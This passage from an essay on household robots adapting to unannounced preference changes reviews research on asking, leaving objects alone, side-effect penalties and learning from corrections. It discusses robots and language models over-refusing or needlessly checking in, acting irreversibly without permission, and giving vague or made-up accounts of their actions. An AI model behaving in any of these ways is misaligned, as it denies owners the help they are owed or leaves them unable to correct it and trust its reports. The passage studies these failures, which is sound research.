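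In one study, 18 people used the system while tidying objects in a simulated home. The robot's questions reduced the effort participants needed to work out what it still had to learn, from 4.67 to 2.72 on a seven-point scale. These ratings don't measure how people feel about the interruptions. One participant said he would hardly have volunteered how he used things and where he kept them. The study didn't measure whether what the robot learned was accurate, and it covered a single session, so nobody's routine had time to change.

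It is less certain whether language models can find the right questions unaided. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and a set of records with missing facts and outdated entries. In one example, the records still list a worker's certificate that has lapsed. A simulated person has the missing facts but answers only questions about specific things, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

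What makes the benchmark useful is its way of measuring what each fact is worth. For a hidden fact h, a solver computes

regret(h) = minimum over plans x of max(loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true)

Regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know a fact h. If the same plan is best whatever h is, the regret is zero and there is no point in asking. Many facts that matter have a "twin" that sounds just as important but has zero regret. For example, one vehicle's deadline for returning to the depot may change the best route, while a similar deadline for another vehicle makes no difference.

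By the same test, the agent needs to know now whether somebody left the mugs on the shelf on purpose. Not knowing why a resident wants them there causes zero regret this morning, because the reason matters only once there are clean mugs to put away.

The four language models that Tang and colleagues tested were poor at telling such facts apart. With facts missing, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they started with all the facts. One model hardly asked anything. The other three learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37 percent of the facts that mattered and 39 percent of the twins.

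These planning problems are harder than unloading a dishwasher, and a home robot may have only two or three sensible questions to choose from. Still, the agents mostly failed to find out what was wrong with their records, even though they knew they should ask before planning.

An agent that waits for people to complain may still not learn what it got wrong. Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the person who had the facts the agent lacked. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An agent that asks directly at least lets the owner know what information it needs.

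### When a stale memory leaves no room for doubt

This argument depends on the robot having some doubt. Suppose it has put mugs in the cupboard for six months without a complaint and sets p at 0.01. Under the cost rule, it should clear the shelf, at an expected cost of 0.1. If the household has in fact moved its mugs, the actual cost is 10. The rule works correctly, but the robot's estimate of p is bad, so it will clear the shelf again the next morning unless p changes.

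Better questions don't help when owners change their arrangements without saying so. EgoAsk's memory filter treats a note such as "mugs: cupboard" as a question the owner has already answered. A worked example in its instructions teaches the model to stay silent when it already has a note about how someone uses a cup. Liang and colleagues found that, on household tasks, an agent that could only ask did worse after a switch than an agent with no memory.

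The best reply is that a robot shouldn't stay confident for so long. Its doubt could grow as a memory gets older. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running language-model agents over long periods, halves the confidence in a stored fact every 30 days by default:

confidence now = original confidence × 2^(−age in days / 30)

*CAPTURE* (2026), on the memory of personalized assistants, uses a similar exponential decay but counts from the last time something confirmed the memory. That is a better starting point for a home. Every time a resident takes a mug from the shelf or the cupboard and puts it back, the robot gets fresh evidence. (Mugs that are in the cupboard because the robot put them there confirm nothing.)

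How often the robot asks depends heavily on how fast its confidence decays. A robot that starts out 99 percent sure of the cupboard and uses the 30-day half-life drops below 95 percent in under two days. If it treats all the lost confidence as a chance that the mugs belong on the shelf, it should then ask, and it would repeat the question every couple of days. If it assumes instead that the household changes any given convention about once a year, the chance of an unnoticed change takes about 19 days to reach 5 percent.

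In the earlier year-long example, the robot got 265 evenings wrong. If it had asked every 19 evenings, it would have got only 13 wrong and asked 19 questions over the year. That is worthwhile if the robot only has to keep track of mugs. But if it had a hundred conventions to keep up to date and no other evidence, it would ask about five questions a day.

A robot asks fewer questions if it doubts the old arrangement only when something looks out of place. Suppose a lasting change is the only good reason for mugs to be on the shelf. With the likelihoods used earlier, a robot that starts at p = 0.01 reaches 0.04 after one sighting and 0.17 after two. Under the cost rule, it wrongly clears the shelf once, then asks on the second morning. Even a robot that starts out nearly certain that nothing has changed therefore asks fairly soon, as long as it counts the mugs as evidence.

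*Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots* (2020) gives a dialogue in which a robot called Golem-III finds noodles on the snack shelf when they should be on the food shelf. It asks the user whether to change the noodles' preferred place, then updates its records. The household in the scenario includes a child who leaves things in the wrong place, so asking makes more sense than assuming either a mistake or a new rule. The dialogue illustrates how the robot reasons but doesn't measure how often such questions help.

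Other agents may not notice the surprise. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognize that a later remark has made an earlier memory false when nobody says so directly. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that he has broken his leg, so a good assistant should stop planning his commute by bike. Across 400 such cases, the best model answered 55.2 percent of the test questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. Newer models may do better, and mugs on the wrong shelf contradict a memory more plainly than a broken leg does. But when a resident mentions her bad shoulder, the robot has a reason to doubt where the mugs go, and many current assistants would probably miss it.

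A proof by Liang and colleagues seems to count against asking, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose doubt grows with time or surprise. They prove that if preferences can switch, an agent that never learns from corrections will make mistakes in a constant fraction of rounds, however long it runs. The proof assumes that no round is ever ambiguous to the agent, and a robot with growing doubt breaks that assumption.

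No one has shown that it would succeed, either. *Springdrift* reports checks that its decay formula behaves as intended, and Chao and colleagues measure whether models detect and act on a change, but neither tests whether growing doubt leads an agent to ask. No one appears to have published an experiment that gives a household agent this kind of doubt, changes the home without telling it, and counts both the mistakes it avoids and the needless questions it asks when nothing has changed.

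## The case for leaving things where they are

A household robot can follow a simple rule: if it doesn't know why something moved, it doesn't move it back. Suppose it remembers that four mugs belong in the cupboard but finds them on a shelf. It only has to notice that somebody else put them there and that nobody has told it why. It doesn't have to doubt its memory, so the rule works even when the robot is confidently wrong about where the mugs belong.

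Under the illustrative losses used earlier to decide when a question is worth asking, the owner loses at most 2 units if the robot leaves the mugs and they turn out to be clutter. She loses up to 10 if it returns them and she had put them there on purpose. A robot with a good estimate of p should weigh these losses by their probabilities, and it will sometimes be right to tidy up. After an unannounced change, though, the estimate is often wrong, as it was for the robot that set p at 0.01 after six quiet months. If that robot had compared the worst cases instead, it would have left the mugs and lost nothing.

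By the same standard, asking is better still, with a loss of 0.5, but only if the owner answers. If she doesn't, the worst-case loss is 2.5 for leaving the mugs and 10.5 for returning them.

Leaving the mugs also means the robot can still put them in the cupboard tonight. If it clears the shelf now, it destroys the neat row by the coffee machine, which is the best evidence of what the owner wanted. If the mugs are clutter, somebody else left them there, so the robot hasn't made the kitchen any worse.

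### Changing only what the owner has permitted

Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked out a strict form of this rule in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). They describe a home as a list of features, such as the position of each box, whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The robot knows that it may change some features, called free, and must never change others, called locked. The rest are unknown because the owner hasn't mentioned them, and the robot treats them as locked until she says otherwise.

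It then looks for the best plan that changes only free features. For each state of the home s and action a, let x(s, a) be the number of times the robot expects to take that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. The robot maximizes

Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

where r is the reward for the task. It must also set x(s, a) to 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Further constraints keep the plan consistent with how the world works.

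A robot this strict may find only a very slow plan, or none, so Zhang and colleagues let it ask for permission. In their example, the owner wants the robot to turn off a switch on the far side of a room. The fastest route would dirty a clean carpet. On two slower routes the robot moves a box and opens a door, and on the slowest it goes around the boxes and opens the same door.

To find out which features are worth asking about, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature. That plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet matters. Next it plans with the carpet off limits, and the new plan involves a box and the door. It repeats this with combinations of the features it has found until no new ones turn up. The room also has a third box and another door, but none of the plans would change them, so the robot never asks about them.

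Suppose the robot may interrupt the owner only once, with a question about a fixed number of features. It chooses the question that it would regret least in the worst case. Let c be the set of features that she would in fact allow it to change, and let u(q, c) be the value of the best plan it can safely follow after asking question q. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

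where q′ is any other question of the same length. The robot asks the question with the smallest MR.

Suppose the robot needs to make room for some clean bowls. Moving the mugs would save it five minutes and moving the fruit bowl would save three, but it can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the mugs, the worst outcome is that they are locked and the fruit bowl is free, which gives a regret of three minutes. If it asks about the fruit bowl, it could miss the chance to save five. So it asks about the mugs, and if the owner says no, it leaves both where they are and takes the slower way.

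In 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets, the method matched an exhaustive search and needed much less computing time as questions got longer. It did best against simpler methods when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

A robot that may change nothing without permission can always stay safe by doing nothing. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) rules that out by requiring the robot to reach its goal. The robot starts with no permitted plan and asks about one feature at a time until it finds a plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it tells the person that it can't do the job safely.

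The order of the robot's questions affects how many it has to ask. Suppose it has two possible plans. Both involve moving the mugs, but one also involves moving the toaster and the other the kettle. The robot gives the mugs a 50 percent chance of being free and the toaster and kettle 60 percent each. These probabilities come from an example by Zhang and colleagues, with kitchen objects added. If the robot starts with the toaster, because a yes is more likely, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the mugs, it needs only 1.7, because a no about the mugs rules out both plans.

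### When permission goes stale

This rule has a serious weakness after an unannounced change. Suppose the owner showed the robot how to put mugs in the cupboard during the robot's first week, so the robot lists their position as free to change. When the household later moves the mugs to the shelf, nobody thinks to withdraw that permission. Even a robot that follows the rule strictly may then clear the shelf, because its list still allows it to move the mugs.

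Both papers assume that the robot's list of free features agrees with the owner's. The 2020 paper also assumes that features keep their values unless the robot changes them. Its theoretical support for choosing good questions relies on the set of unknown features never growing. This assumption is reasonable for one trip across a room, but over a year in a kitchen, some permissions will lapse, and features that were once free should become unknown again.

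A narrower permission would help, such as "You may move mugs from the dishwasher to the cupboard", which doesn't cover mugs already on the shelf. Zhang and colleagues mention permissions that depend on circumstances, such as leaving inner doors open only while the outer doors are shut, though these make planning harder. A robot could also return an object to the unknown list whenever it finds the object somewhere the robot didn't leave it. With that addition, the strict rule would protect the four mugs, but neither paper tests such a change.

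### Penalties, and what counts as a change

A designer can penalize changes instead of forbidding them. The robot then maximizes its task reward minus a penalty, λ · d(s, b). Here s is the actual state of the home, and b is the baseline state that the robot compares it with. The function d measures how different the two states are, and λ sets how much the difference matters.

In the mug example, the result depends almost entirely on the baseline b. Let d be the number of objects whose positions differ from b. If b is the kitchen as the robot found it this morning, leaving the mugs incurs no penalty and returning them incurs 4λ. If b is the kitchen as the robot remembers it, leaving them incurs 4λ and returning them incurs none, so a penalty meant to make the robot cautious pushes it toward putting the mugs back when the owner doesn't want that. Using this morning's kitchen as the baseline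 solves the problem only if the owner moved the mugs before the robot started work.

| Baseline | If the owner moved the mugs overnight | If she moves them at noon, while the robot is working |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen as the robot remembers it | Returning them avoids the penalty | Returning them avoids the penalty |
| The kitchen as found this morning | Leaving them avoids the penalty | Returning them avoids the penalty |
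| The kitchen as it would be if the robot had done nothing today | Leaving them avoids the penalty | Leaving them avoids the penalty |

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a baseline of the last kind. They reason that side effects matter because people may want the robot to do other things later in the same place, so they reward it for keeping possible future tasks achievable. On its own, that reward would give the robot a reason to take food away from someone who is eating, because eaten food can't be used in later tasks. To remove this incentive, they give credit for a future task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable by default, for example if the robot had done nothing. They prove that this works when actions have predictable results.

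The baseline in Krakovna and colleagues' method represents what would have happened anyway, which may be bad. Even if the mugs are clutter, they would have been on the shelf without the robot, so they don't count as the robot's side effect. Krakovna and colleagues take the baseline as given and leave how to choose it to later work.

Choosing what to compare a robot's actions with is hard when the robot stays for years. Nobody can say what the kitchen would look like if the robot had done nothing since the day it arrived. The robot could instead compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but then it has no reason to correct its earlier mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go to the store. The wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome,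 so the robot avoids no penalty by closing the door. Similarly, if a robot wrongly put the mugs in the cupboard yesterday, the penalty discourages it from returning them to the shelf today, because they would stay in the cupboard if it did nothing.

Penalties based on future tasks also do little to discourage a robot from putting a mug where the owner doesn't want it. In the predictable case, Krakovna and colleagues give each task a credit of γ^max(n, n′), where n is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, n′ is the number it would take if the robot had done nothing, and γ is slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, the robot needs ten steps to carry the mugs between shelf and cupboard, and there are two possible future tasks, "mugs on shelf" and "mugs in cupboard". Leaving the mugs earns 1 + 0.904, or about 1.90. Returning them earns 0.904 + 0.904, or about 1.81, which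 is 5 percent less. Breaking them earns nothing, so the robot has a much stronger incentive to avoid dropping a mug than to avoid misplacing it.

A designer can protect the mugs by going back to counting every moved object, but then the penalty blocks wanted changes too. If clearing four stray mugs is worth 2 to the owner, the robot will do it only when 4λ is less than 2, so with λ above 0.5 it leaves them even when it is certain that they are clutter. A penalty on all change also led the robot in Shah and colleagues' experiment to break the toy train. The penalty contains no information about what people want, so no value of λ can separate wanted changes from unwanted ones.

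The wording of the task can determine whether returning an object counts as a side effect, before any penalty applies. Moving the mugs on the shelf back to their old place is a side effect if the owner says "unload the dishwasher", but it may be what she asked for if she says "tidy the kitchen".

A robot also has to learn from people how much inconvenience they will accept to avoid side effects. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that collecting this feedback takes a lot of effort and that the answers may be biased or late. They also classify the 2018 method as one for irreversible side effects. An owner can move a mug back in seconds, so treating a moved mug like a broken vase is probably too strict, at least when she hasn't suggested that she minds.

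### Systems that can decline to act

Most tidying systems have to choose a place for every object, so they can't decline to put one away. APOLLO, a system Collin and Ayub published in June 2026, adds "unplaced" to the list of surfaces. Its small model gives each object a probability for every surface and for "unplaced", and picks the highest. If the top two are nearly tied, the object goes to a language model. In the researchers' test with whole rooms, the cut-off was a gap of 0.05, so a mug at 0.41 for the shelf and 0.38 for "unplaced" would go to the language model.

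For this test, a language model played 30 residents of ten types and arranged objects in 150 rooms. One type crowds everything onto the furniture, and another keeps most things off it. The table shows how often each system made the right decision.

| System | Right surface, for objects that belong in the room | Left unplaced, for objects that don't | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 30% | 22% | 25% |
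| APOLLO's small model alone | 17% | 56% | 38% |
| APOLLO | 25% | 47% | 39% |

APOLLO does best overall, but the scores are low. Averaged over the ten types of resident, about 30 percent of the objects awaiting a decision should have stayed unplaced, so a robot that never put anything away would be right about that often, which is better than ContextSortLM. The language model handled 57 percent of the objects here, compared with 23 percent in the earlier, simpler test. In the most complicated third of the rooms, APOLLO left only 38 percent of the unwanted objects unplaced.

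No real person's preferences went into these rooms, and the researchers partly set the share of unplaced objects themselves. More importantly for the mugs, "unplaced" means that an object doesn't belong on the furniture, not that the robot is unsure. When APOLLO is unsure, it consults a language model, which then has to give its own answer. In these tests, APOLLO decides only about objects that aren't on any surface yet. It would leave the four mugs on the shelf only because they are already on a surface.

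The large models that plan robots' actions seem to need encouragement to hold back. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, May 2026) tested six of them on 6,069 instructions, each paired with a photograph of a real scene. In every case the model should have declined to act or asked for clarification. Some instructions mentioned an object that wasn't there. Others could refer to several objects or depended on personal taste, such as a request for "my favorite drink".

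The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0 percent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robots' actions, did so on 16.5 percent. On average, the six models held back 41.3 percent of the time when the object was missing but only 2.6 percent when several objects fitted the description. GPT 5.4's most common error was to pick one of the possible objects and carry on. Giving it more time to reason made it hold back less often, perhaps because it used the extra time to find workarounds.

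Simple instructions helped a lot. On 1,000 of the tasks, Yeke and colleagues told two models that declining was acceptable and showed them examples. Gemini Robotics then held back on 93.6 percent of these tasks, up from 18.2 percent, and GPT-5.4 Mini on 88.6 percent, up from 15.4 percent. But a model that refused every request would have scored 100 percent, so these results don't establish that the prompt fixes the problem. The benchmark has no instructions that a robot ought to carry out, so it can't show whether the same prompt would make a robot leave dirty plates on the table. The photographs also come without a history, so none of the tasks involves a memory that the scene contradicts. Newer models may behave differently.

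### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, bears on the same choice. It gives the example of a programmer who asks for help with one bug. Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. It should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The firmest guidance, which does not extend to anything as minor as a misplaced mug, is that Claude should avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks for them.

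The example of the bugs suggests that an agent in the kitchen should leave the mugs where they are and mention them at dinner. A mention is gentler than a question because the owner can ignore it. But Askell and Carlsmith don't regard inaction as automatically safe. They write that failing to help usually has a downside, and they count needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault.

OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, give similar guidance. An earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask where appropriate, and to limit the damage from mistakes by controlling side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, similarly says agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects.

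OpenAI revised the Spec in October. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, and for faithfulness to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences. In the mug case, the memory conflicts with the rest of the context. An assistant that gives more weight to its memory will clear the shelf, sincerely believing that the owner wants this.

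If the robot leaves the mugs where they are and mentions them later, the owner can drink her coffee without interruption. But by evening the dishwasher is full of clean mugs, which the robot is supposed to put away. If she hasn't said anything by then, it has to choose between the shelf and the cupboard and risk being wrong.

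## The case for acting and accepting correction

The clean mugs have to go somewhere tonight, and the robot can put them where it thinks they belong. If it picks the cupboard and the owner wanted the shelf, she finds out when she next makes coffee. She moves them in a few seconds and tells the robot, which stores the new place, so the household is inconvenienced only once.

Some changes leave no trace before the robot acts, so no other approach can reliably catch them. If the household decides to start keeping mugs on the shelf while every mug is in the dishwasher, the robot will put them in the wrong place unless it happens to ask that evening. A designer can still control how bad that mistake is and how many more follow it. So the robot should act in ways that the owner can see and easily reverse, and it should update its memory the first time she objects.

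The owner also has nothing to correct while her arrangements stay the same. In the earlier example of a home with a hundred conventions, each changing about once a year, a robot that relied on asking had about five questions a day for her, whereas one that relied on correction would need about two corrections a week.

### Question, action, correction

Liang and colleagues have worked out this position in the most detail, although their agent also asks questions. When a user says "bring me my favorite drink", the agent searches its notes about that user. If it finds nothing relevant and can't tell which drink the user means, it asks one question and saves the answer before it moves. It then chooses an action based on the instruction, the scene, its notes and any answer.

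If the action is wrong, the user says so. A language model checks whether her remark contains anything personal ("thank you", for example, doesn't) and, if it does, condenses it into a note for the agent's memory.

A correction arrives whether or not the agent had any doubt, so it can fix a stale memory that an uncertainty gate would miss.

### One mistake per switch

To prove that an agent needs corrections, Liang and colleagues imagine a home where mugs go either in the cupboard or on the shelf, and the right place switches once, on a random evening. The kitchen looks the same every evening. This is a worst case, because mugs already on the shelf would reveal the change. An agent that is confident enough never to ask, and that ignores corrections, receives the same information whenever the switch happens, so its choices can't depend on the timing.

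On evening t of T, the cupboard is wrong if the switch has already come, which has probability t/T. The shelf is wrong if it hasn't, which has probability (T − t)/T. Even if the agent picks the safer option every evening, its expected number of mistakes is

(1/T) · Σ min(t, T − t) ≈ T/4

Over 365 evenings, that comes to about 91 mistakes. The agent gets this total by using the cupboard for the first half of the year and the shelf for the second, whatever the owner does. An agent that uses the cupboard all year makes 183 mistakes on average. Both totals grow in proportion to T, so neither agent makes mistakes less often as time passes.

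An agent that updates its memory at the first error makes far fewer mistakes. If the correction reveals the right action, as Liang and colleagues assume, the agent makes at most one mistake per switch, however long it runs. In the earlier year-long example, this agent gets one evening wrong instead of 265.

Ambiguous rounds, where even the best guess has a fixed chance of being wrong, are where questions come in. Let g be the fraction of rounds that are ambiguous, m the number of possible answers to a question, and k the number of questions the agent asks in each ambiguous round. Liang and colleagues assume truthful answers and questions chosen so well that each answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was. The expected number of mistakes is then at most about

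K + g · T / mᵏ

Suppose a year has two switches and one evening in ten is ambiguous. If the agent asks one question with four possible answers on each ambiguous evening, it makes at most about nine mistakes on those evenings, plus two for the switches. A second question lowers the nine to about two. More questions can reduce that number almost to zero, but they don't reduce the K mistakes from switches, because an agent with a stale memory doesn't ask.

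### What happened when the preferences changed

Liang and colleagues compared four agents: one with no memory, one that could only ask, one that learned only from corrections, and one that did both. Language models simulated most of the users' behavior. In the home and office domain, 40 users each gave the agent 30 tasks per phase, such as fetching an item or putting one away. In the shopping domain, 20 users each gave it 45 tasks, and it had to choose one of three products or buy nothing.

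In phase 1 each agent started with an empty memory and learned from whatever feedback it could use. Phase 2 tested it on new tasks without feedback. Phase 3 repeated the scenes and instructions from phase 1 but changed what the users wanted, and phase 4 tested the agent again without feedback. The changes in the home domain were drastic. One user, Alex, who used to want herbal tea when drowsy, now wanted an energy drink. Users who had liked things stored on high shelves for hygiene now liked them on low shelves so they were within reach.

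| Agent | Home and office, before the change | Home and office, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the home domain, corrections accounted for nearly all of the gain in success after the change. Adding questions raised success by half a point, which is less than the margin of error on either figure. (One passage in the paper gives 67.9 and 70.5 percent as the results after the change, but those figures are from the test before it.) Questions were more useful at the start of phase 1, when they prevented a run of wrong guesses.

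The agent with no memory improved from 32.3 to 44.8 percent without learning anything. Liang and colleagues had deliberately given the original users odd tastes, so reversing those tastes probably made them easier to guess. The higher score therefore overstates how well this agent would do in a home whose new convention is odder than its old one.

In shopping, the agent that could only ask did much better than the one with no memory, 56.0 percent against 27.0. So old notes don't always hurt an agent that can't learn from corrections. In the home domain, the researchers reversed the users' beliefs, which made most of the old notes wrong. In shopping, they reshuffled the users' tastes at random, which would have left some notes true. Each product also had three features that mattered, so an agent that knew one could still see a reason to ask about another.

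A stronger language model didn't help the agent that could only ask questions. When GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o, that agent's success rate in the home domain after the change stayed at 35.1 percent, while the rate for the agent that only received corrections rose to 77.1 percent. That fits the theory, since an agent with an outdated note and no correction still lacks the information it needs, even with a stronger model.

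The results also fall well short of limiting the agent to one mistake per switch. The agent with both kinds of feedback went through the phase 3 tasks several times and still failed about three in ten tasks in phase 4. Each user had preferences in nine categories, many of them dependent on mood or time of day, and the agent can't learn where to store the snacks from a remark about tea. Moving house or having a baby might change this many of a real household's conventions at once, which is much harder for an agent to handle than the owner moving the mugs.

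### When the owner says nothing

The simulated users are very good at correcting the agent. When it brings one of them herbal tea, the user begins, "You might not know that I changed my previous preference", and asks for coffee, so the agent learns of the change after one wrong drink. In shopping, a program names the feature that made the purchase wrong.

A real owner may be distracted and put the mugs back on the shelf without saying anything. Liang and colleagues' agent updates its memory only from remarks, so its note still reads "mugs: cupboard" and it puts them there again the next evening. The owner may also misspeak, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot handle mistaken corrections.

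Suppose the owner corrects the robot aloud with probability c each time it gets the mugs wrong. After a switch, the robot makes 1/c mistakes on average before it learns. If c is 1, it makes one mistake, as in the theory. If she corrects it one time in five, it makes an average of five mistakes, and if she corrects it one time in twenty, it makes twenty. In that last case, she would be better off with the earlier robot that asked about the mugs every 19 evenings.

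The robot can recover some of this by treating her actions as corrections too. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, one sighting of mugs on the shelf raised p, the probability of a lasting change, from 0.1 to 0.33. Suppose the robot clears them away and finds them back on the shelf the next morning. If that happens 60 percent of the time after a lasting change and 3 percent of the time otherwise, p rises to 0.91. A second ordinary sighting would have raised it only to 0.69. Wrongly clearing the mugs away therefore gave the robot useful evidence, but through an experiment the owner had not agreed to.

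The owner can't correct a move she doesn't know about, so the robot also needs to keep her informed. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos of household robots and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out, and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. The largest group, 21.4 percent, was about details of how the robot had carried out its task, and people new to robots devoted a larger share of their questions to these details.

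In one of the written reports, the robot says that it "picked up various items and put them back where they belong". An owner who has changed her arrangements can't tell from this that anything is wrong. If the report read "moved four mugs from the shelf to the cupboard", she could spot the mistake before she reached the kitchen. If the robot also kept a record of where each mug had stood, it could reverse the move when she told it to. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without such records a language model may make up answers about what the robot did.

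### What the owner can undo

Under Liang and colleagues' scoring rule, an agent loses no more for sending the wrong object to landfill than for bringing the wrong drink. But it matters a lot to the owner whether she can still correct the mistake.

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | What her correction achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug | Yes, in seconds | Restores the kitchen and fixes the robot's memory |
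| Turning off the heating | Yes, but the house stays cold for a while | Warms the house again and fixes the memory |
| Mixing two piles of papers | Slowly, because the order is lost unless the robot recorded it | Fixes the memory, but she has to sort the papers |
| Throwing something away | Only until someone empties the bin | After that, fixes the memory and nothing else |

Papers are an awkward case because the owner may not notice for weeks that the robot has merged her piles. Every sheet is still in the house, so the mistake looks harmless, but by the time she needs one for her tax return, the robot may have merged several more piles.

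Software assistants can do permanent damage too. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) describes a customer who wants a child's soccer jersey deep-cleaned and mentions that the label allows only a cold wash. The assistant picks a suitable programme from the machine's 30 options. If she didn't mention the label, and the assistant remembered that this family washes its sports kit hot, it could choose a hot wash and ruin the jersey before she could correct it.

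The case for acting first therefore doesn't hold when a correction can't restore what the owner had, or when she probably won't notice the mistake until it is too late. One mistake per switch is a good record when the robot is handling mugs, but that one mistake could lose a passport. The robot should ask first about such things or leave them alone. The rule for deciding when to ask questions would also recommend this when a mistake would do serious harm.

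A designer can make some mistakes easier to correct. The robot could put anything it classifies as rubbish in a box by the door for two weeks, much as a computer keeps deleted files for a time. It could photograph a pile of papers before touching it. These precautions take up space and time, and the box helps only if somebody looks in it.

### Alexa Hunches

Amazon has offered a version of this approach in ordinary homes since the winter of 2020–21. When Amazon (2018) announced Hunches, a feature of its voice assistant Alexa, the plan was for Alexa to ask before acting. If a customer said good night with the living-room light on, Alexa would mention the light and offer to turn it off. Grossman (2020), in *Now Available*, told device makers that customers could now choose to let Alexa act without asking, for example by switching off lights or adjusting the thermostat when it guessed they were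 asleep or out. Amazon released the option to customers in January 2021, according to *Alexa Can Now Adjust Your Smart Home Devices Without Needing to Ask* (2021).

Alexa's automatic actions mostly covered devices whose settings an owner can easily change back. The suggestions Amazon announced in 2018 included door locks, but Gizmodo's *Alexa Can Now Proactively Act on Hunches on Its Own* (2021) lists lights, plugs and thermostats for automatic actions, with a correction from Amazon that locks were not supported. The writer, who owned a connected coffee maker, had worried that Alexa would brew coffee in the middle of the night until the grounds ran out. The type of device is only a rough guide to the risk, though, because a smart plug may power the pump in a fish tank rather than a lamp.

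An owner's explicit plan can override the feature. With Honeywell Home thermostats, Grossman explains, turning on the thermostat's own schedule disables Hunches.

Amazon Science's *The science behind Hunches* describes how Alexa chooses what to control. One model predicts the state of each device from its past use, its name and the group it belongs to. Another builds on this to predict whether the customer would accept a hunch. The app also has a page for feedback on automatic actions. The models pool patterns from many homes, so even a customer with a single smart bulb can get hunches. But a household with a new and unusual habit may get predictions that suit other households better.

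Unlike mugs, smart-home devices can report when somebody switches them by hand, and Grossman lists such reports among the things Alexa learns from. An assistant could therefore detect a correction even if the owner says nothing. But Alexa takes many of these actions when it guesses that the owner is asleep or out, which is when she is least likely to notice a mistake. An owner who is still up reading will turn the light back on, but one who left it on for the weekend to deter burglars may never learn that it was turned off.

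In 2026 Amazon still treats Alexa's suggestions and automatic actions differently. Suggestions are on by default, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*, while *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* explains how customers can set up automatic actions and choose the types they want. Temperature has separate switches for when customers are asleep and when they are away, according to *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches*. The newer Alexa+ can also learn preferences and suggest Routines, which are automations such as starting the coffee when the morning alarm goes off.

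Amazon is less cautious. By default, Alexa adds devices to groups based on their names or on how people use them together, according to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Automatic Grouping?*. If an owner moves a lamp from the living room to the bedroom, it might stay in the living room group and leave her in the dark when she says "turn off the living room". She could correct this quickly, but she might not guess the cause.

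In 2023 Amazon reported that Alexa started 40 percent of smart-home actions without customers saying anything. That figure doesn't measure how often customers immediately reversed those actions, and field studies of owners' reactions are better evidence of the harm such mistakes cause. Even after a clear correction, it can be unclear what the assistant should store. If it turns off a lamp at eleven and the owner turns it back on, the assistant was wrong that night, but the owner may have a deadline that week or may have started going to bed later.

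## Can a robot tell a lasting change from a passing one?

If an agent could tell early whether a change would last, it could infer what to do and would rarely need to ask anyone. Otherwise, it has to ask or leave things alone until that becomes clearer.

Waiting does make it clearer, because passing changes end. Let π be the share of changes in a home that turn out to be for good, and S(n) the share of passing changes that are still in place after n days. Once a change has lasted n days, the probability that it is for good is

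π / (π + (1 − π) · S(n))

Suppose one change in five is permanent. Half of the passing changes end within two days, 90 percent within a week and 98 percent within two weeks. The probability that a change still in place is permanent then starts at 0.20 and rises to 0.33 after two days, 0.71 after a week and 0.93 after two weeks. It rises much more slowly than in the earlier mug calculation, which reached 0.91 in three mornings by treating each morning as independent evidence.

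To tell a lasting change from a passing one more reliably, the robot needs a clue to the cause, such as a suitcase in the hall or a resident in bed at noon.

### An illness that comes back

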